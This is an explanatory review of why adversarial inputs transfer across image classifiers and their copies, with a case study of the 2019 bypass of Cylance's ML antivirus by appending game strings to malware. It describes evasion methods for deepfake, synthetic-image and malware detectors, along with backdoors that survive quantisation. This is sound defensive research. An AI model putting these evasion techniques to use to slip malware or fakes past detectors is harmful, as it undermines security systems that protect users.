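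Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, sets out the definition. A feature is a function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its mean is zero and its variance is one. If there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful when y·f(x) is clearly positive on average. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has altered each input to make the feature as misleading as possible:

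E[ min { y·f(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

If a feature has an average of 0.4 and the permitted perturbation can lower it by 0.6 on every input, its robust usefulness is −0.2. The feature helps on ordinary inputs but causes errors under attack, so a classifier that relies on it heavily will be both accurate and vulnerable.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on relabelled adversarial images. For example, they would alter a photograph of a dog slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. After training on such images, the new network classified many unaltered photographs correctly. The visible content of its training images did not match their labels, so Ilyas and colleagues concluded that it had learned from the perturbations. If so, the perturbations in the images labelled "cat"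 must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

In one version of the experiment, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog was labeled "cat". The rule that the new network learned from the visible content therefore fails on ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that the network could still learn the fragile features.

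A second set of experiments also suggested that the weakness comes from the data. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes how Ilyas and colleagues derived a dataset from the internal representations of a robust network. Models trained on it seemed to inherit some of that network's robustness.

Goh (2019), replying in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of features that people recognise, such as the outline of a cat. He found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the relabelling experiment, which leaves at most 64.5 points for fragile features. The version in which every dog becomes a "cat" is less open to this objection, because faint traces of a cat would have to compete with a clearly visible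 dog.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial inputs that exploit quirks of one classifier and don't correspond to any pattern in the data. There is no particular reason for another classifier to have the same quirks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates inputs that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which neither add nor remove a feature of the data.

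If an adversarial input found while examining an incident doesn't fool a second classifier, it may depend on a quirk of the first. Another input that uses a fragile feature could still fool both.

### Features packed into shared directions

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, which is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers think a network represents each feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in this space. A network usually represents more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, which uses only 512 numbers to distinguish 1,000 image classes.

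Storing more features than there are dimensions is known as superposition, and its cost is that features interfere. When a later layer reads feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

where aⱼ is the strength of feature j, vⱼ is its direction, and vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. Ordinary inputs contain few features at a time, so the sum stays small. An attacker can raise many features slightly at once. If feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising each of those by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading of j, although nothing in the picture has much to do with j.

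Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small networks that had to represent many classes in only a few dimensions. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict the best perturbation, and projected gradient descent found nearly the same one (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). When a network had as many dimensions as classes, training left its class directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed.

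They also used these networks to study transfer. Training tends to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little. Regularities in the data therefore limit how the directions can be arranged, and two networks that learn from highly regular data arrive at almost the same arrangement. One network's arrangement may be a rotated copy of the other's, but this makes no difference to the best perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues compared 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of data:

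| Training data | Adversarial inputs that transferred |
|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 5% |
| Inputs linked in pairs | 33% |
| Classes arranged in a ring, with neighbours often active together | 98% |

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on small photographs of ten kinds of object and varied the number of dimensions in the layer just before the final scores. With two dimensions, the overlaps predicted well which other classes an attack would push up or down (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten the correlation was only 0.16. Heavy regularisation also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79. This seems to conflict with Demontis and colleagues' finding that regularisation makes a model harder to fool, but the correlation concerns the form an attack takes, not how often it succeeds.

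According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), these image classifiers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant while the correlation changed. Giving the last layer more room therefore did not make them robust, so interference there cannot be the whole cause. Stevinson and colleagues themselves say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary.

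Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions, they found that more superposition made a network more vulnerable, and that training a network to resist attack reduced superposition. Their evidence for ResNet-18 was indirect because they could not control superposition in a real network. An auxiliary network that separates a layer's activations into features worked better on the more robust versions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* objects that other differences between the versions could explain this. It also cites Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features in another way and found that it can rise as a network becomes more robust.

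Superposition and fragile features are compatible explanations. Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelling experiment as a sign that perturbations consist of overlapping combinations of useful features, which would explain why a new network can learn from them. The explanations differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on the direction each network gives it. On either view, classifiers make the same errors largely because they learn from similar data, so sharing data should increase transfer even between different designs.

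### Sixty deepfake detectors

A large experiment from September 2026 makes it possible to check this. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 classifiers that label a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. Developers rarely train such a detector from nothing. They take a backbone, the part of a network that turns a picture into features and that has already learned another task, and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on the new task. The 60 detectors cover every combination of the following:

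- six backbone designs, of which three are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and three are transformers, which compare patches of the picture with one another
- two kinds of pretraining, on the general photographs of the ImageNet collection or on face recognition
- five sets of fine-tuning data, with swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four kinds together.

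Mamede and colleagues took 2,000 manipulated pictures and altered each one separately for every detector, to make that detector classify it as authentic. They limited the change in any pixel value to 8 of 255 levels. They used two attacks and made 240,000 altered pictures in all. One attack was AutoAttack, without the objective that needs at least three labels. The other used Carlini and Wagner's margin, averaged over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on average against the detector they targeted.

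They then tried the pictures on all the other detectors. Transfer from detector A to detector B can differ from transfer from B to A, so each attack gave 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs.

Pairs that share a backbone may also share other properties. To separate the effects, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared a given property with pairs that did not, holding the other relevant properties of source and target fixed. The table gives the increase in attack success rate from sharing each property, in percentage points.

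| What source and target share | AutoAttack | Margin attack with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuning data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the ranking depends on the attack, so a defender can't predict from any single property which models will fail together. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone react similarly to fine local changes, while detectors with the same data learn overlapping patterns. They also suggest that each attack exploits one kind of similarity more than the other. This explanation is a conjecture, because they didn't measure gradients or internal representations.

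In nearly half of these comparisons, the source and target had the same pretraining as well as the same backbone, so they began fine-tuning from the same weights. Part of the 22.3-point backbone effect may therefore reflect what both models inherited from those weights.

The effect of pretraining is more informative about separately trained models. In most of those comparisons the backbones had different designs, so the detectors couldn't have inherited the same weights. They shared only the images and task of their pretraining, and under the margin attack this was associated with a large increase in transfer. Together with the 19.0 points for shared fine-tuning data, this is good evidence that data create common weaknesses. However, the detectors pretrained on faces also had different fine-tuning settings, such as learning rates, so pretraining was not the only difference between the two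 groups.

Average transfer was low, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the margin attack, but an attacker who can choose the best source for each image succeeds much more often. Ten sources that each fool the target on 7% of images would together fool it on only 7% if they all succeeded on the same images, but on 70% if no two succeeded on the same image. The detectors were closer to the second case. When the attacker could use both attacks and every other detector as a source, at least one altered version of the image fooled the target 96.4% of the time.

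Mamede and colleagues repeated the calculation after excluding every source with the target's backbone design and every source whose fine-tuning data contained all of the target's manipulated pictures. The success rate was still 64.5%. AutoAttack alone reached 29.7%, and the margin attack alone reached 62.6%.

The 64.5% is an upper limit because a picture counts as a success if any of 60 to 80 altered versions fools the target, and an attacker without feedback from the target wouldn't know which version to use. The calculation also allowed sources with the same kind of pretraining as the target, the property that increased transfer most under the more successful attack. Even so, a low average over a few sources is weak evidence that a detector is safe.

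Mamede and colleagues trained each detector design only once, so they cannot tell how much the results would vary between training runs. They also tested only undefended detectors and used a single perturbation limit. Many of the detectors were mediocre. On a common measure of how well a detector ranks manipulated pictures above authentic ones, where guessing scores 50%, they averaged 75.3% on the full mixture of manipulations and 62.6% on faces from another collection. A small change is enough to make a detector miss a manipulated picture that it only just recognises, so attacks might transfer less between better detectors.

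### Classifiers trained to resist attack

Adversarial training, the most common way to make a classifier more robust, trains a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. It discourages the use of fragile features but may not remove the weakness that classifiers share. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the weaknesses that survive this training can become more alike across classifiers.

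One study compared four ordinary image classifiers of different designs with four adversarially trained ones of the same designs. For each picture and classifier, it marked every pixel value as +1 if raising it would clearly increase the loss, −1 if lowering it would, and 0 if changing it made almost no difference. It then computed the cosine between the resulting maps for each pair of classifiers, averaged over 100 pictures. The average was close to zero when at least one classifier in the pair was ordinary, and consistently positive when both were adversarially trained. The adversarially trained classifiers' sensitive pixels were concentrated on the objects in the picture, whereas those of ordinary classifiers were scattered.

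Wang and colleagues also measured transfer with projected gradient descent on 500 pictures that all the classifiers had labelled correctly. With changes of at most 4 of 255 levels, attacks on the adversarially trained classifiers gave these results:

| Source model | ResNet-50 as target | ConvNeXt-B as target | ViT-B as target | Swin-B as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% (direct) | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
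| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% (direct) | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% (direct) | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% (direct) |

The average transfer rate is only 5.8%. Inputs made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time, so the absolute difference is small. The similarity is clearer when transferred attacks are compared with direct attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the classifier. Against adversarially trained classifiers, transferred attacks succeeded on average about 18% as often as direct ones. Transfer between the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was weak in both directions, at 0.4% and 5.6%, although the two have the same design.

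An attack designed for transfer did no better among the adversarially trained classifiers, averaging 5.9%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer comes from the classifiers' similarity rather than from the attack's design.

When the perturbation limit was raised to 16 of 255 levels, average transfer among the adversarially trained classifiers rose to 37.2%. Wang and colleagues warn that perturbations of this size can reduce accuracy by damaging the picture. Damage is unlikely to explain all of this transfer, because at the same limit, inputs made on the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for inputs made on the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the finding of Demontis and colleagues that inputs made on smoother models transfer better. A published robust model may therefore be useful for attacking ordinary ones.

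Wang and colleagues conclude that a breach of one defence can expose the whole family, but their results for classifiers support only a weaker claim. Their most striking figure, an average transfer of 80.4% at 4 of 255 levels, comes from a separate experiment on methods that try to clean a picture before a classifier labels it. All the systems in that experiment used the same classifier after the cleaning step, and the attacker had full access to it, so the figure is weak evidence about separately trained classifiers.

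## What happens to the flaw when a model is copied, compressed or fine-tuned?

Separately trained classifiers share at most their data and design. Copies and descendants of a model also share weights, so their gradients should be more similar, and an input that fools one is more likely to fool another. How much more likely depends on whether an organisation installed the same file twice, converted it to run on a smaller chip, or trained it further for a new task.

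### Exact copies

Two instances with the same weights, input processing and decision threshold give a file the same label unless rounding changes the result. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The software libraries that do a network's arithmetic add numbers in different orders to suit different processors, so instances on different processors can produce very slightly different scores.

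Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, ran the same networks on six linear algebra libraries and searched for inputs so close to the decision boundary that two libraries would produce different labels. On a network that classifies small colour photographs, the search succeeded for 9 to 18% of starting pictures when both libraries ran on ordinary processors, and for 95 to 96% when one ran on a graphics processor. The search required full access to the model and both libraries.

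Ordinary adversarial inputs rarely land in these narrow gaps. Carlini and Wagner's attack produces inputs near the boundary, but two libraries never gave these inputs conflicting labels when both ran on CPUs, and did so in only 1.76% of cases when one ran on a GPU. Inputs designed to be misclassified with high confidence lie further from the boundary, where rounding matters even less. A defender can therefore expect an input that fools one exact copy to fool the others.

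If a supposedly exact copy labels such an input correctly and the score is right at the threshold, rounding may be the cause. A clear difference suggests another file, threshold or form of input processing. An attacker could also have caused the mismatch. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, shaped a model's decision boundary so that a chosen input gets different labels on different hardware. This is a form of poisoning, and a check on only one machine could miss it.

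### Same weights, different surroundings

Installations of the same file often differ in what happens before or after the network runs. The effect of the threshold is easy to calculate. Mamede and colleagues measure how far an input is from changing its label by

m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p(x) is the score, between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. The classifier reports an object, such as a person, when the margin m(x) is zero or more. If a company's phone app has a threshold of 0.5 and its door camera has one of 0.8, a picture with a score of 0.95 has a margin of 2.94 on the app but only 1.56 on the camera. An attacker therefore has to reduce the margin only about half as much to hide a person from the camera. The higher threshold prevents false alarms but makes the camera easier to evade.

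Resizing an image can remove the perturbation. Suppose an instance shrinks pictures by averaging blocks of four pixels. If the attacker raised two pixels in a block by 0.01 and lowered the other two by the same amount, the average doesn't change and the perturbation disappears. If the attacker raised all four, it survives in full. Image compression has a similar effect because it stores fine detail less precisely than broad shapes. A perturbation with a coarse pattern, such as a patch, is therefore more likely to work across instances than one made of fine speckle.

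Many experiments leave out the differences in lens, lighting and sensor noise that cameras add. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, tested networks for very small devices by sending pictures directly to the chip in place of the camera's signal. Their results show what happens to the flaw in the network, but a printed picture held in front of the device might have less effect.

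### Quantised and pruned copies

Quantisation stores a network's weights, and usually its intermediate results, at lower precision. With 8 bits, a number can take 256 values, and with 2 bits only four. Some chips for small devices, such as Google's Coral Edge TPU, run only quantised networks, so a company that moves a classifier from a server to a doorbell may have to quantise it.

A linear classifier shows why the flaw should survive rounding. Suppose its weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Rounding each weight to the nearest of 256 evenly spaced values leaves the cosine between the old and new weights above 0.9999, and even with four values it is about 0.95. A perturbation made for the original therefore keeps nearly all of its effect. In a deep network, rounding errors build up from layer to layer, so the perturbation may lose more of its effect.

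Huckelberry and colleagues attacked 8-bit networks and their 32-bit versions with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels. On photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 40.2% at 32 bits and from 85.3% to 38.0% at 8 bits. For a person detector, it fell from 86.5% to 74.4% at 32 bits and from 86.1% to 75.7% at 8 bits. The two versions were about equally vulnerable. Huckelberry and colleagues call their attack specific to quantised hardware, but this only means that rival attacks did better on the 32-bit networks.

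Quantisation may force an attacker to make larger changes to an input, but much of the apparent protection in earlier results came from the choice of attack. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costa and Pinto in which one version of Square Attack cut the accuracy of a 32-bit network from 88.3% to 6.1%, but that of the 8-bit network only from 87.5% to 82.3%. Square Attack relies on small changes in the network's score, which rounding can hide. An attack that used only labels cut the accuracy of both networks to below 8%, although it changed pixels by more on the 8-bit network (0.08 compared with 0.01).

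For patches, the results vary more. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, made patches on 32-bit networks and tried them on versions with lower precision. They summarise the attack success rate as above 70% even at 2 bits, but this holds for only some of their networks:

| Target network | Attack success at 32 bits | Attack success at lower precision |
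|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, small photographs, patch made on ResNet-20 | 84.2% | 79.6% at 8 bits, 75.2% at 2 bits |
| VGG-16, small photographs, a different kind of patch | 95.8% | 41.8% at 8 bits |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet photographs | 98.1% | 64.9% at 5 bits, 52.3% at 2 bits |
| Swin-S, ImageNet photographs | 91.8% | 62.1% at 8 bits |

The method of conversion seems to matter as well. A developer can round the weights after training, or simulate the rounding during training so that the network adapts to it. In one of Guesmi and colleagues' tests, a network attacked by projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.03 had 3.2% accuracy at full precision, 8.3% when rounded after training, and 52.6% when trained with simulated rounding. The last figure may partly reflect gradient masking, so an evaluator should repeat the test with an attack that doesn't depend on the quantised network's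 gradients.

Backdoors can survive conversion too. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a planted trigger still worked more than 90% of the time after quantisation to 8 bits. Another trigger was designed to work only after quantisation, so testing the original file is not enough to rule out a backdoor in the converted one.

Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting the weights that contribute least. For a linear classifier, the cosine between the original and pruned weights is simply the length of the remaining weights divided by the length of all of them:

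cos θ = ‖w_kept‖ / ‖w‖

If a developer deletes half of the weights and these account for 10% of the weight vector's squared length, the cosine between the original and pruned vectors is √0.9, or about 0.95. By this calculation, a pruned copy should keep most of the flaw. But developers usually retrain the network after pruning, which may turn the gradient further from the original.

### Models trained on another model's outputs

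In distillation, a developer trains a new network, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The new network learns the original's behaviour but does not copy its weights, so the two are more like classifiers trained separately on similar data.

The experiment by Huckelberry and colleagues is a case of this kind, except that a larger network learned from a smaller one. They sent the device 50,000 pictures and trained their own network using only the labels it returned. This substitute agreed with the device on about 83% of photographs of objects. They made all their altered pictures on such substitutes, so the drop from 85.3% to 38.0% measures how well a flaw in the derived network carries over to the original.

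It is harder to tell how much of this transfer came from copying the outputs, because the 50,000 pictures came from the original model's training data and the labels it gave them were mostly correct. Adversarial inputs built on a network trained on the true labels might have transferred nearly as well, but Huckelberry and colleagues didn't make that comparison. Getting the labels took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip.

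### Classifiers built on a frozen backbone

Many developers freeze a pretrained backbone (leave its weights unchanged) and train only one or a few new layers on top. The label for an input x is then h(F(x)), where F is the backbone and h is the new layers. Anyone can download F, so an attacker may know it without knowing h.

Knowledge of F can be enough, because h receives nothing but the features. Suppose the attacker alters a picture x of one person until its features equal those of a picture t of another person. Then

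F(x + δ) = F(t), so h(F(x + δ)) = h(F(t))

whatever h is. In practice the match is only approximate. If h is a single linear layer, the lead of one label over another can differ between the two pictures by at most the distance between their features times the length of the difference between the two labels' weights. With a distance of 0.1 and a length of 2, the lead changes by at most 0.2. If the classifier recognises the person in t with a lead of 1.5, it will give the altered picture the same label.

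Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, demonstrated this attack on four classifiers. They call the public pretrained model the teacher and the classifier derived from it the student. The attack imitated the teacher's features at the last frozen layer, or at a late layer if no layers were frozen.

| Student's task | Teacher's layers left frozen | Targeted attack success | Untargeted attack success |
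|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The four rows differ in task and in the size of the permitted perturbation, so freezing isn't the only possible cause of the decline. But Wang and colleagues also varied the layer they imitated for each student. For traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen one, and was lower for earlier and later layers. After layer 10, the student's weights no longer matched the teacher's, and features in much earlier layers are hard to imitate with a small perturbation.

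They also tried fooling the teacher with a standard attack and sending the resulting inputs to the student, but fewer than 0.3% of them worked. The standard attack targets the boundaries between the teacher's labels, and the student has different labels and boundaries. If a published adversarial input for a public model fails to fool a classifier built on that model, that is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier resists other attacks.

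An attacker without a suitable target picture can instead push the features away from their original values. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, did so by maximising

1 − cos(F(x + δ), F(x))

with projected gradient descent. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 pretrained backbones and found that this simple attack came close to the success of an attacker with full access. Knowing the backbone's weights was at least as useful as knowing every detail of the classifier's training without any weights. They also report that it beat Square Attack, but they allowed that attack only 10 queries per picture, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack. Their success rates for transferred inputs also count pictures that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack.

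### Detectors of synthetic images

Detectors of AI-generated pictures often consist of a frozen backbone and a small set of final layers. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), Musso, Battocchio and colleagues attacked detectors built on three backbones: CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and two other transformers, Swin and DINOv2. The attacker knew the backbone but not the final layers.

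Pushing the features away from their original values worked only about half the time, probably because a two-label detector's output depends on few of the many directions in which features can vary, and a push in another direction doesn't change the label. Musso and colleagues therefore trained their own stand-in for the final layers on real and synthetic pictures to find the direction that separates the two. They then used projected gradient descent to move each picture's features across the boundary between them. The table gives attack success rates when the attacker used the detector's own backbone.

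| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the detector | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Backbone and stand-in layers | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| Backbone only, features pushed away | 50% | 51% | 28% |

The stand-in attack succeeded at least 98% of the time whether the CLIP detector had one, two or three final layers. It still succeeded 98.5% of the time when the attacker had only 100 real and 100 synthetic pictures from the detector's training data. Success fell to 85% when the attacker trained the stand-in on a different collection of pictures, and to 70% when the attacker also didn't know how the developer had varied the training pictures, for example by cropping or blurring them.

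The attack was much weaker between detectors with different backbones. Inputs made on CLIP fooled Swin about 56% of the time, and vice versa, but inputs made on either fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8 to 10% of the time. Inputs made on DINOv2 fooled CLIP 31% of the time and Swin 28% of the time. The first thing for a defender to find out about a detector of this kind is therefore which backbone it uses.

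Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's better results to smoother features. A weak test could also explain them, because even the attack with full access took only 14 steps and succeeded only 62% of the time, whereas such attacks usually succeed nearly every time on undefended networks. All three detectors were also mediocre to begin with, scoring between 79% and 88% on unaltered pictures, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

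### Fine-tuning the whole network

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights helps against some attacks but isn't a reliable defence. It changes the features, so the attacker's copy of the backbone matches the model less closely. In the 2018 flower classifier, this cut the success rate of targeted attacks to almost zero, but more than a third of untargeted ones still succeeded. Arakelyan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning greatly weakened attacks made on sibling models (other classifiers derived from the same backbone), but attacks made on the backbone itself remained effective. The fine-tuned deepfake detectors of Mamede and colleagues were also easier to fool when the attack was made on a detector with the same backbone design.

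Training more layers also isn't always an option, because it can require more data. With 50 training pictures per person instead of 90, Wang and colleagues' face classifier reached 97.69% accuracy when they trained only the last layer, but 19.1% when they trained two more. Developers with little data therefore tend to train only the last layer, which leaves the model more vulnerable.

Such descendants are common among models in phone apps. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, searched 62,822 Android apps and extracted 267 models from 101 of them. Of these models, 182 were identical because they came from the same Google software for vision tasks. Of the other 85, 43 closely resembled a public model in structure.

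Huang and colleagues then attacked the models of ten apps with pictures they had altered using the most similar public model. Averaged over eleven attack methods, 23% of these pictures fooled the app's model, compared with 7% when they used a random public model. Success rose with the similarity between the app's model and the public one. However, they used only ten pictures per app, and the two app models most similar to their public counterparts were also the easiest to fool using a random model, so similarity may not fully explain the result. In a follow-up paper, *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) trained their own two-label classifiers from the public model they had identified and used those to make the altered inputs, much as Musso and colleagues later did with their stand-in layers.

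### Do flaws pass only from parent to child?

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, write that a parent's vulnerability spreads to its child, "but not the reverse", because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and runs in one direction. They use this claim to explain why an investigator needs to know which model came first, but their experiments on tracing descent don't test it. They cite a finding by Tan and colleagues (2025) that adversarial prompts made on a language model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts made on unrelated models. This is evidence that vulnerabilities pass from parent to child, but it doesn't show whether they also pass from child to parent.

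The formula from Demontis and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the claim, because the angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the source. Suppose the cosine of that angle is 0.6, the parent's gradient has length 4 and the child's has length 2. With a perturbation of size ε, an input made on the parent raises the child's loss by 0.6 × 2 × ε = 1.2ε, and one made on the child raises the parent's loss by 0.6 × 4 × ε = 2.4ε. Each has 60% of the effect of a direct attack on the same target, but the input made on the child causes the larger increase in loss.

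Tests can still show attacks transferring better in one direction than the other, as they did between DINOv2 and CLIP. A likely reason is that the DINOv2 detector was harder to fool in every test. The order of training can't explain the difference, because neither backbone was derived from the other.

There is also some direct evidence that adversarial inputs transfer from a derived model to its original. Huckelberry and colleagues trained substitute models on a device's answers, and inputs produced with those substitutes fooled the device. When a child model is trained with its parent's backbone frozen, the two share that backbone, so an input that distorts its features in the child also does so in the parent. Whether the parent then gives a wrong label depends on its own final layers.

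Ogawa and colleagues are right about flaws that arise during fine-tuning. The parent doesn't have a backdoor that somebody plants in the child, or a quirk of the child's new final layers. But an investigator can't tell from a single adversarial input whether a flaw is new or inherited, so an organisation that finds a flaw in a fine-tuned classifier should also test the parent and the parent's other descendants.

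| Kind of copy | Expected inheritance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same file, input processing and threshold | The same label, unless the score is within rounding error of the threshold | Strong; follows from the calculation and agrees with tests on six libraries |
| Same file, different input processing or threshold | The flaw remains, but a particular input may fail | Good; known mechanisms and several measurements, few of them under attack |
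| Quantised to 8 bits | About the same for small perturbations; patches lose between 2 and 54 percentage points | Moderate; two recent studies with varied results |
| Quantised to 2–5 bits | Patches still succeed about half to three quarters of the time | Limited; one study |
| Pruned | Probably most of it | Weak; a calculation for linear classifiers |
| Trained on the original's outputs | Considerable for object photographs, less for detecting people | Limited; one study, which tested transfer from the derived network to the original |
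| New final layers on a frozen backbone | Often close to full access if the attack targets the features; almost none if it targets the parent's labels | Strong for the first part, from three studies; one study for the second |
| All weights fine-tuned | Usually reduced, by an amount that is hard to predict | Moderate; studies differ on how much protection remains |
| Parent of a vulnerable fine-tuned model | Likely if the flaw lies in shared features; none if it arose in fine-tuning | Limited; mainly theory and indirect evidence |

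## What has happened when classifiers in use were fooled?

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed that adding harmless text to a malicious file could get it past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that rates files with a neural network. The same text worked on most of the malicious files Skylight tried, and the vendor shipped the same model to many customers. Skylight, the vendor and a public coordination body each published an account, so readers can follow the case from discovery to repair.

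### How added text fooled an antivirus product

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how Cylance's product scores a program file. The product first turns the file's properties, such as its timestamp, number of sections and text strings, into 7,000 numbers. A neural network condenses these to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and finally to a single score. In the product's log, this score runs from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless.

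A short list of exceptions can override the score. If a file is similar enough to a program on the list, the product treats it as known to be good or bad. Skylight first considered making a malicious file resemble an approved program. But the comparison uses thousands of features, and some are very hard to change.

Text strings are much easier to change. The product looks up every string in a large table, and each match alters some of the 7,000 numbers. It counts a string even if the program never uses it, so an attacker can add strings to the end of a file without changing what the program does. One of the approved programs was a well-known video game. Skylight suspected that the vendor had also trained the network to treat text from such programs as a sign that a file is harmless.

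To test this, Skylight took a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a hacking tool that extracts passwords from Windows. The product gave it a score of −852. When Skylight added text from the game to the end of the file, the score rose to +999. Skylight then removed the strings that the model didn't recognise, which reduced the added text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes.

The researchers had nearly full access because the model runs on the customer's computer. They wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring component, so they could test files privately. They found a universal perturbation for files without calculating a gradient. They read the code to find a promising kind of feature, guessed which values would look harmless, and tried the simplest possible edit.

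The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. Skylight also tried it on a larger set of 384 malicious files, and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives the success rate as over 83%. When Skylight added the text several times, 340 of the 384 files (88.54%) passed as harmless.

### The dispute and the repair

*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) is a public notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws. It gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85% and adds that the vendor measured 50% in its own tests. The notice doesn't describe those tests, so the reason for the difference is unclear. CERT concluded that an attacker would need little effort in either case. Even at 50%, an attacker who altered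 four different malicious programs would get at least one through 94% of the time, if the chances are independent.

The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance, also objected to the word "universal". It described the method as a way past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and pointed out that the product also protects memory and controls scripts and devices. Skylight had used the word to mean that the same addition works on almost any malicious file. In that sense the claim is nearly right, although the product still detected 44 of the 384 files.

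The vendor's reply is about a separate question, whether the rest of the product would stop a file that the classifier had missed. Skylight ran altered files on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and nothing blocked them. However, Skylight didn't specify in its account which other protections were switched on, so the test doesn't show whether a fully configured installation would have blocked the files.

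The vendor made three changes:

- The parser, which extracts the features, now checks for tampering and keeps manipulated features from affecting the score.
- The model detects when certain features have a disproportionate influence.
- The model no longer uses the features that were easiest to manipulate.

CERT expected these changes to stop Skylight's particular strings from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgment on successful attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes manipulation harder. It therefore advised customers to install the patch and to scan files elsewhere, for example on the mail server.

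Some installations received the fix later than others. Skylight had published its findings on 18 July without giving the vendor time to prepare a patch. The vendor corrected the scoring in its cloud service first and announced that new software for customers' own computers would follow within days. According to CERT's notice of 1 August, any product that had connected to the vendor's services since 21 July should have received the patch automatically. A computer that had stayed offline could still have been running the old model.

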